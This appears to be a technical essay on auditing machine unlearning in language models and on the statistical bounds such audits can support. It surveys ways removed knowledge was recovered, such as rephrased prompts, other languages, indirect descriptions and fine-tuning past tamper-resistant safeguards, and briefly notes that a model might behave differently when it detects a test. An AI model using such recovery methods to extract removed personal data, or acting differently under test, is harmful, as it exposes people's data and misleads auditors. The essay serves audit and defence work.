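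The search program could measure how much of the secret each answer contained, an advantage outsiders lack. Running prompts in groups, as the search did, may also have contributed to the recovery, because it can slightly change the model's arithmetic. When the researchers ran the list in groups of eight prompts, this target leaked on one prompt. Feng and Stiller therefore don't attribute the recovery to the new prompts alone.

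Each method exposed at least one target that the other missed. Of the 30 targets that both covered, the search recovered 15 secrets. The list exposed 14 of those 15 targets and ten others that the search had missed.

The researchers wrote the eight options for each part of the prompt themselves, so the 4,096 clean answers were not a random sample of everything an attacker could type. An auditor who treated them as one and reported a bound of 0.07% would have had no basis for it.

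### Good records that a new kind of attempt overturned

Kaur cites work by Broomfield and others on how safety training can fail to carry over to prompts with the same meaning but a different structure. Unlearning has failed in the same way several times, and some of the new recovery attempts took very little effort.

#### Harry Potter

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) was one of the first demonstrations of unlearning in a language model. Eldan and Russinovich trained a Llama 2 model to forget the Harry Potter books, using about one hour on a single GPU. They tested it with 300 prompts, each written by GPT-4 from a random passage of the books, and measured the model's next-token probabilities on another 30. Their score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 on the 300 prompts and from 0.244 to 0.006 on the 30.

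The record was very good, but the researchers reported a few leaks, such as the model including Hogwarts in a list of fictional schools. If all 300 prompts had failed, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would have been 1%. The researchers also warned that their tests might miss knowledge that more adversarial methods could extract. They compared checking for unlearning to jailbreaking, and published the model so that others could challenge it.

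Shostack (2024) took up the challenge in *The Boy Who Survived*, running fewer than a dozen trials on a home computer. Two of the ten queries he counted produced answers that named Harry Potter, and two more came close. He asked the model what a muggle is in two nearly identical questions, one right after the other. The first answer named a "harry harris series" and the second attributed the word to the Harry Potter series "by Terry Pratchett", so chance played a part.

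Suppose the success rate on the original prompts was 3%, which allows for the few known leaks. Ten independent attempts at that rate would give two or more successes only 3.5% of the time, so Shostack's queries probably had a higher success rate than the original prompts. This calculation is only a rough guide, because he picked the queries by hand and some were nearly identical.

The leaks were also shallow. Eldan and Russinovich had said that the remaining knowledge was available on Wikipedia, and an answer that names the wrong author fits that description. Shostack disproved the claim that the model could no longer recall anything related to Harry Potter, but he didn't show that it could still retell the books. Scholten and colleagues later found more leaks when they sampled many answers from the same model.

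Shostack had not read the full paper before he started. He thought this helped, because otherwise he would have assumed the researchers had dealt with a word as obvious as "muggle" and probably wouldn't have tried it.

#### Another language

Translating a question doesn't change the fact it asks about. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck used a translated version of TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors, to unlearn facts in one language and test for them in others. They used TOFU's statistical test rather than counting recoveries. The test compares the unlearned model's responses with those of a model never trained on the fictitious authors. The unlearned model passes if the p-value is above 0.1, meaning that the test finds no clear difference between the two.

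The table shows their results for a Llama 3 model. Before unlearning, every value was below one in 100 billion.

| Language of the test | After unlearning in English | After unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 (pass) | 0.0017 |
| Spanish | 0.197 (pass) | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 (pass) | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 (pass) | 0.090 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.154 (pass) |

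An auditor who tested the second model only in Hindi would have passed it, although it failed in the other three languages and even in Hindi written in Latin letters. The first model did much better, and its one failure was fairly narrow.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the facts can be recovered. Models badly damaged by unlearning also fail, because their responses differ from those of an undamaged model. Unlearning in English lowered the Llama model's general score in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28, so some of that failure may be due to damage. Lizzo and Heck also caution that they tested only one unlearning method, on fictional facts.

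*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) has more direct evidence. Its researchers taught a Qwen model the same facts in English, Chinese and Russian, then unlearned them in English only. The model's score on the facts fell from 97 to about 4 in English, but only from 97 to about 88 in Chinese and from 87 to about 83 in Russian. A long series of failed attempts in English would have given a low bound, even though the facts were still available to anyone who asked in Chinese.

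Unlearning in one language does sometimes remove the knowledge in others. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the forget set wrong. Applying it in English or Japanese removed the knowledge almost completely in every language, but applying it in Arabic left noticeably more in the other languages. The paper also found that strong forgetting often came with broad damage to the model's other knowledge. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, attacks in other languages worked far less often than most attacks in English. An auditor can't predict the result in one language from the result in another, and so has to test each language that the claim covers.

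#### A description in place of a name

Most tests of unlearning ask about a person by name. The multiple-choice questions in *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) instead give one fact about an unnamed person and ask which other fact is about the same person. Maharjan and Liu made a Qwen model unlearn facts about Elon Musk, then tested it on questions it had answered correctly before unlearning.

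Unlearning with NPO reduced the overlap between the model's answers to direct questions and the correct answers from a score of 0.31 to 0.11. But the model still got 65% of the indirect questions right, and it wrote Musk's name in its reasoning for 92% of them. Two other methods gave similar results on the indirect questions, but they had barely lowered the score on direct ones, so those models had not appeared to unlearn the information in the first place.

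#### Attacks left out of training

Some developers try to make unlearning survive fine-tuning by simulating attacks during training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) trained a model against simulated attacks of 64 steps, then tested it with 26 real attacks, most of them 500 steps long. After the attacks, their model averaged 35% on hazardous biology questions, while models with other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%. The original model scored 71%.

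The protection depended on which attacks the researchers had simulated. It was weaker against some kinds of fine-tuning and some learning rates that the training hadn't covered. The researchers trained one version with a particular kind of attack and another without it, then attacked both in that way. Accuracy reached 58.7% in the version trained without the attack and 29.7% in the version trained with it, where guessing would be expected to give 25%.

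Tamirisa and colleagues had included that attack in training because it had broken earlier versions, and they added some of the 26 tests for the same reason. This is a sensible way to build a safeguard, but it means the 26 attacks aren't a random sample from any population. Even if all 26 had failed, the 11% bound from the exact formula wouldn't have applied to the next attack somebody invented.

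Tamirisa and colleagues' tests were less random than they had thought. Other researchers found that the model's resistance to 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues then discovered that a software library had been overriding their random seeds, so they had tested only orders that had also occurred during training. After they fixed this, the protection still held up for 500 steps against nearly all the attacks, but at 1,000 steps it varied with the order.

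*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that later attacks got past safeguards of this kind.

### The bound still holds for the declared population

A defender of these bounds can reply that none of these cases proves a bound wrong. A bound from 300 failed English prompts applies only to English prompts, so a leak in Chinese doesn't contradict it. In Feng and Stiller's study, where the truth is known for every prompt, the bounds would have been wrong far less often than the method allows.

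This reply is correct, and sufficient for some purposes. For example, a company may want to know how often ordinary users will come across a removed fact by accident. If the auditor samples from real users' questions, the declared population is the one the company cares about, at least until users' habits change. A bound can also help a developer compare two versions of a model on the same attacks, or show that a crude, common attack no longer works.

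The reply doesn't help someone worried about deliberate recovery, who wants to know whether an attacker will succeed. Attackers don't draw their prompts from the auditor's list. Defending the bound this way keeps the number but narrows the claim, sometimes to one few readers care about. An auditor who reports that "at most 1% of attacks succeed" has left out the condition that made the claim true, which is that the prompts come from the auditor's list.

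### Remedies that restore part of the guarantee

An auditor can make tested and future attempts more alike. Each remedy below addresses one way they come to differ.

#### Random draws from a wide population

The random draws that suit fine-tuning runs work for prompts too, with a broad range of methods, languages and formats. The bound then also limits the success of attackers who prefer some of these options to others. Suppose a method makes up a share w of the draws and succeeds at the rate q. It contributes w × q to the overall rate, which is at most U, so

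q ≤ U/w.

After 300 failures, a method that made up 20% of the draws has a success rate of at most 5%. The limit rises to 20% for a method that made up 5% of the draws, and to 99%, which is practically no limit, for one that made up 1%. All these limits hold together at 95% confidence because they follow from the same bound on the overall success rate.

The same reasoning covers attackers with a mixed strategy. If an attacker is never more than c times as likely as the auditor to make any particular attempt, the attacker's success rate is at most c × U. With U at 1%, an attacker who triples the weight of some languages and drops others succeeds at most 3% of the time. But if an attacker always uses one prompt that the auditor's program would have drawn once in 100,000 attempts, c is 100,000 and the bound is useless because it exceeds 100%. If the attacker uses a prompt the program could never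 have drawn, the bound doesn't apply because no value of c is large enough.

#### Held-out families

To keep a developer from tuning the model to the test, the auditor can keep some attack families secret, and should choose them at random. Suppose the auditor randomly divides 40 families into 20 that the developer may train against and 20 that stay secret. The secret families are then a fair sample of families from the same source that the developer hasn't seen. If all 20 secret families fail, the bound for a new family is 13.9%, as before, but the developer's training can't have lowered it artificially.

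An auditor who tests only with attacks that the developer trained against would miss a gap like the one that Tamirisa and colleagues found.

Once the auditor has revealed a held-out attack family, the next audit needs a new one, just as each round of patching needs fresh prompts. Keeping attack families secret also doesn't help with attacks that neither side has thought of.

#### Fresh auditors

Different people think of different attacks, so the auditor can recruit others who haven't seen the developer's paper or the earlier results, give each the same budget, and count each person's whole campaign as one attempt. If ten such people fail, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed is 26%. Shostack's experience suggests that not knowing how the developer built the defense can help. Including some people who do know would also make sense, since a real attacker may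 have read the paper.

The ten attackers have to be a fair sample of some larger group, and they probably won't be. People who answer the same advertisement may have taken the same courses and may use the same tools, and the most capable attackers may not apply.

An open challenge, like the one Eldan and Russinovich issued, reaches more people but gives no bound if nobody succeeds. People who fail seldom publish, so the auditor doesn't know how many attempts were made.

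#### Watching after release

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also keep counting harmful events after release. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* describes a running test that triggers withdrawal of the system when these events become too frequent to fit an agreed rate. The test's limit on false alarms holds even if episodes aren't independent, as long as the chance of a harmful event never exceeds the agreed rate while nobody is attacking. But the test can react only to successful attacks that the developer has already noticed, which is too late if a single recovery does the damage.

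#### An attacker who chooses freely

None of these remedies covers an attacker who can try anything. Each enlarges or refreshes the population of attacks behind the bound, but the attacker can still use an attack from outside it. Even within that population, a bound on the average success rate is consistent with a few attacks that work every time, and the attacker needs only one of them.

Feng and Stiller prove a strict version of this for an auditor who follows a fixed procedure and can see only whether each prompt leaks. The auditor has to try every prompt on a list before declaring the list free of leaks, because any untried prompt could leak. That is feasible for 4,096 prompts, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are more than 10^93 prompts of 20 tokens.

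Reading the model's weights doesn't solve the problem in general either. Feng and Stiller show that checking a claimed leak is easy, but deciding whether any prompt leaks is NP-complete, and nobody knows a method for such problems that is always fast. They found fast methods for some simplified models, but not for the kind that companies release.

A developer can instead build the system in a way that guarantees protection against every prompt. In one of Feng and Stiller's examples, a filter checks each answer for the secret and replaces any answer that contains it. This works whatever the prompt and requires no sampling. But the filter stops only the leaks it recognizes, and anyone with the model's weights can run the model without it.

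## Reporting a bound and judging someone else's

An auditor who reports a bound also has to publish the details behind it. Suppose an insurer trained a model on letters to its customers, and 300 of them asked it to erase their data. After the developer unlearned the letters, an auditor could report a clean record like this:

> The auditor tested version 2.1 of the unlearned model, with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1. Each attempt used one new prompt to ask for the mobile number of a customer drawn at random from the 300, and allowed one answer. The auditor drew 40 attack families from 110 that the developer had not seen, made 50 attempts in each, and left out six families that also failed on the original model. None of the remaining 1,700 attempts produced a customer's complete number. The grader catches at least 86% of real recoveries. At 95% confidence, at most 2.9% of such attempts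 succeed if the correlation within families is 0.5, and at most 13% whatever the correlation. This was the second of at most two planned rounds, after the first version leaked.

The insurer might prefer a shorter version: "Extensive testing showed that no knowledge could be recovered." But "could be" makes this a claim about everything anyone might try, rather than a record of what one auditor tried. Leaving out the details can also hide specific problems.

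| Missing detail | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The auditor tested a different version, or only its most likely answers |
| Population of attempts | Every prompt was in English, or the developer had trained against them all |
| Unit | The "2,000 attempts" were 2,000 probes in one campaign |
| Budget | Each fine-tuning run stopped after ten examples |
| Success criterion | An answer with one wrong digit counted as a failure |
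| Grader's sensitivity | The grader missed numbers written out in words |
| Number of attempts | There were only 20 |
| Confidence level | The auditor never calculated a bound, or used a level of 50% |
| Correlation | The prompts were paraphrases of five ideas |
| Stopping rule | Several earlier versions leaked |

Someone judging another auditor's claim should first ask for the unit and the number of attempts. These are enough to calculate the bound, assuming independent attempts and a perfect grader. Correcting for related attempts, missed recoveries or repeated rounds can only raise that bound.

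### Kaur's template and table of claims

Kaur proposes a 22-field template for reporting tests that found no harmful behavior. About half of the fields matter for any audit of an unlearned model: the attack procedure, the unit, the number of attempts and of successes, the answers per prompt, the correlation, the exact bound, a second bound that allows for the correlation, the attack's success rate on a model known to have the knowledge, and the results on held-out attack families. Most of the other fields concern the odds that a model is unsafe, and an auditor needs those fields only if someone will use the report to decide whether to release the model. The template has no fields for the grader's sensitivity, the stopping rule or a fine-tuning budget, so the auditor has to add them.

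One field asks for the strongest claim that the test supports. Kaur calculates how many independent failures each claim needs:

| Claim | For a rate of 1% | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An upper bound on the rate | any number | any number | any number |
| The odds of this rate are halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
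| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The odds compare a model that leaks at the stated rate with one that leaks half as often. An auditor with 300 independent failures can make the first three claims for a rate of 1%, but for a rate of 0.1% can report only an upper bound.

Careful reporting can also strengthen a claim. If none of the 520 prompts in AdvBench succeeded, the odds of a 1% success rate would fall more than tenfold. Kaur considers this a stronger claim than any that developers now make in the documents they publish with their models.

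Few developers publish enough for anyone to check. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. It was presumably the 4 in 328 from the Claude 2 model card, which was among the nine. None of the documents described how strongly the answers depended on one another.

### Running the attack where it should work

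If an attack fails on a model that has the knowledge, its failure on the unlearned model is no evidence that the knowledge is gone. The auditor therefore runs every attack on a model known to have the knowledge, called a *positive control*. For attacks that use prompts, this can be the model before unlearning. Kaur notes that developers routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on these models.

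For relearning attacks, the original model is a poor control because it gives the answers before the attack begins. A better control is a copy of the original that the auditor has trained to withhold the answers, so that the attack has something to undo.

An attack's success on a control will overstate how informative the attack is if the unlearned model behaves differently when it detects a test, as Kaur warns it might.

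### An invented audit from start to finish

The insurer's model has 8 billion parameters and had memorized the mobile numbers of all 300 customers. The insurer wants to sell the unlearned model to other companies, which would receive the weights, so the auditor tries to recover the numbers through both prompting and fine-tuning. Each mobile number has eight unpredictable digits, so a guess has a 1 in 100 million chance of being right, and lucky guesses can be ignored.

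#### The prompts

Before the first attempt, the auditor lists 150 attack families and plans at most two rounds, each with 40 families drawn at random. The plan divides the 5% error level into 2% for each round and 1% for measuring the grader's sensitivity. In the first round, the model outputs a customer's number. The developer sees the 40 families and patches the model. The auditor then draws 40 new families from the other 110 and makes 2,000 attempts, and none succeeds.

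The same 2,000 prompts recover a number from the original model 31% of the time, but six families of prompts never do. The auditor excludes those six, as planned, so the claim now covers only families that work on the original model. The correlation within families on the original model is about 0.4, and the plan is to use at least 0.5.

Some prompts ask for the number in words, in code or in another language, so a language model grades the answers. It catches 184 of 200 answers that people labeled as recoveries (92%), so its sensitivity is at least 86% at 99% confidence.

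| Corrections so far | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| None (2,000 independent failures) | 0.15% |
| Six families left out | 0.18% |
| Error level of 2% for this round | 0.23% |
| Correlation of 0.5 within families | 2.5% |
| Grader's sensitivity of 86% | 2.9% |

The final bound is about 20 times the first. Correcting for the correlation multiplies it by 11, and the other corrections together less than double it.

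With this correlation, the 1,700 attempts provide only about as much evidence as 150 independent ones. According to Kaur's table, that is barely enough to halve the odds of a 1% leak rate, and the grader's misses make even that doubtful.

#### The fine-tuning runs

The auditor also makes 40 fine-tuning runs on the patched model, each with its own randomly drawn settings and at most 500 steps and 200 examples. The runs may train on the numbers of 200 customers, and the auditor tests the model on the other 100. A run succeeds if the correct number for any of those 100 appears among 20 answers to a plain question about that customer. A program compares the digits, so this part needs no correction for grader error.

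All 40 runs fail, which gives a bound of 7.2%. On a copy of the original model trained to withhold the numbers, the same settings succeed in 31 of 40 runs. Counting only those 31 raises the bound to 9.2%. The plan allowed two rounds here as well, with an error level of 2.5% each, which raises the bound to 11.2%.

The auditor reports a separate result for fine-tuning runs that stay within the stated budget and use settings that work on the control. At 95% confidence, at most 11.2% of these runs recover a customer's number.

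#### Why the two bounds stay separate

Pooling the 1,700 prompts and 31 runs would give 1,731 failures and a bound of 0.17%. That bound applies to an attacker who fine-tunes the model in less than 2% of attempts and sends prompts in the rest. But for someone who buys the model to fine-tune it, the success rate could be as high as 11.2%.

Zhu and Chang give an example of how pooling misleads. Their simulated system included a detector that raises an alarm when conditions change. It was run on 45 batches without faults, 15 at each of three levels of demand. The detector had been set up for the middle level, where it raised no alarms. At the other two levels, where conditions really had changed, it raised alarms in 15 of 15 and 14 of 15 batches. Pooling the three levels gives alarms in 29 of 45 batches, which looks like a false alarm rate of 64%.

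Multiplying the insurer's two bounds gives 0.33%. If the two attacks were independent, that would be an upper bound on the chance that both succeed, but an attacker needs only one to succeed. The attacks probably aren't independent either, because any knowledge left in the weights makes both easier.

If someone makes one attempt of each kind, the auditor can add the bounds to find that the chance of at least one success is at most 14%. Each bound has a 5% error level, so both hold with at least 90% confidence, not 95%. Fine-tuning the model and then using the adversarial prompts on the result would be a third kind of attempt, which neither bound covers.

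Zhu and Chang state which conclusions each result supports and which it doesn't. They had decided in advance to accept a false alarm rate of up to 20% for their fault detector, so with a bound of 13.9% they could call the detector safe by that standard, but they couldn't say that the rate was below 5%. The insurer's auditor could likewise note next to the 2.9% figure that it doesn't cover fine-tuning, other attack families or any particular customer.

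### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the insurer wants to claim that the unlearned model contains no personal data. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set two conditions for calling a model trained on personal data anonymous in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood of obtaining it from queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data was used in training, taking into account "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

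In July 2026, the EDPB published a draft of more general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The consultation ran until October 30, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*. Under the draft, the likelihood of identifying someone doesn't have to be zero, but it must be insignificant in reality.

#### What a bound can contribute

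A bound is useful evidence about the likelihood of obtaining data by the methods that the auditor sampled. The EDPB wants regulators to look at who tested a model, when, how and how thoroughly, and at the results. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR*, from the French regulator CNIL, similarly tells developers who consider a model exempt to document their reasons and, in most cases, to include the results of attack tests. CNIL and three partners are also developing PANAME, a software library for such tests, and CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invites organizations to try it.

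The audit can also report how much time and money an attempt takes. Both are among the factors that decide whether a method is reasonably likely to be used. A fine-tuning run of 500 steps, for example, takes minutes.

#### What a bound can't settle

A bound can't show which methods are reasonably likely to be used, because that depends on who can get the model and what they could do with it. The EDPB lists criminals, rogue employees and intelligence agencies among those to consider, warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper. Its 2024 opinion also distinguishes a public model, which unknown people can attack in unknown ways, from one that only a company's employees can use.

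Methods that the auditor didn't sample might still recover the knowledge. The EDPB similarly says that tests with well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks".

The test also applies to each person separately, while the 2.9% is an average over 300 customers. Suppose the model revealed one customer's number in a third of the attempts about that customer and never revealed anyone else's. The average rate would be only 0.11%, and 1,700 independent attempts would miss the leak about 15% of the time. Under the EDPB's draft, an attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person. To bound every customer's rate at 1%, the auditor would need 299 independent attempts per customer, or about 90,000 in total, with no leaks.

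Under an exception in the draft, an attack doesn't count as effective if it gives the right answer for one person but the attacker can't tell which person that is. The insurer can't rely on this exception, because anyone with a list of possible mobile numbers can call those numbers.

The EDPB doesn't put a number on "insignificant", but the insurer's figures would be hard to defend. At a rate of 11.2%, 30 independent fine-tuning runs would have a 97% chance of at least one success. The true rate may be far lower, but the law requires the insurer to show that its claim is justified. A loose bound can therefore count against a model that has forgotten everything. Even a good result would not be final, because the draft recommends repeating the assessment as attacks improve.

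### Certifying a model without a retrained reference

When nobody can trace how an inference about a person was made, the EDPB suggests comparing the results from the data with and without that person's records. This resembles comparing an unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set. Retraining is usually too expensive, so researchers have looked for tests that don't require a retrained model.

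Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, checked some of these tests on models small enough to retrain. They taught made-up facts to nine models, unlearned some of the facts, and trained matching reference models that had never seen them. With different random seeds, this gave 45 cases.

They first tried a certificate with fixed limits, for example on how well a model must remember the facts it was meant to keep. The retrained reference, which should pass by definition, met every requirement in only 1 of the 45 cases. The limits were too strict for these models, which failed the memory requirement in 41 cases even before unlearning.

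A relative test worked much better. It compares the probabilities a model gives to the forgotten facts with those it gives to similar facts it was never taught. The test rejected the models that still had the knowledge in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44.

Yang and Yeung then built a model meant to pass their tests without unlearning anything. They only lowered the scores of the supposedly forgotten answers by a fixed amount. In 12 of the 45 cases, this model passed every test that only queries the model. Fine-tuning would have revealed the remaining knowledge, because the model relearns the facts almost at once. The insurer's auditor therefore has good reason to fine-tune the model even after 1,700 failed prompts.

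They also proved, under fairly strong assumptions, when a method without a reference can reliably pick out a well-unlearned model. It can do so only if the available measurements determine how well a retrained model would do on the forgotten facts, and they may not determine this if the remaining data helps a model guess those facts. On TOFU, the benchmark about fictitious authors, the retrained model predicted the answers much better than it predicted new facts, and the test rejected all 16 candidate models in each of three runs. Yang and Yeung argue that the right result in such a case is "uncertified". This should be less of a problem for the insurer's mobile numbers, since nothing else in the training data helps a model guess them.

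In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) try instead to disprove claims of unlearning. Their auditor repeatedly trains a model, unlearns randomly chosen batches of data, and guesses from the result which batches were unlearned. If the guesses are right more often than chance allows, they give a lower bound on ε, a measure of how far the unlearned model can differ from a retrained one. At ε = 0 the two are indistinguishable, and each additional unit lets the probability of any outcome differ by another factor of about 2.7.

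Unlearning methods with mathematical guarantees had very small lower bounds on ε, while methods without guarantees often had bounds above 50. A high lower bound disproves a claim that ε is small, but a low one doesn't prove the claim, because the auditor may have guessed badly.
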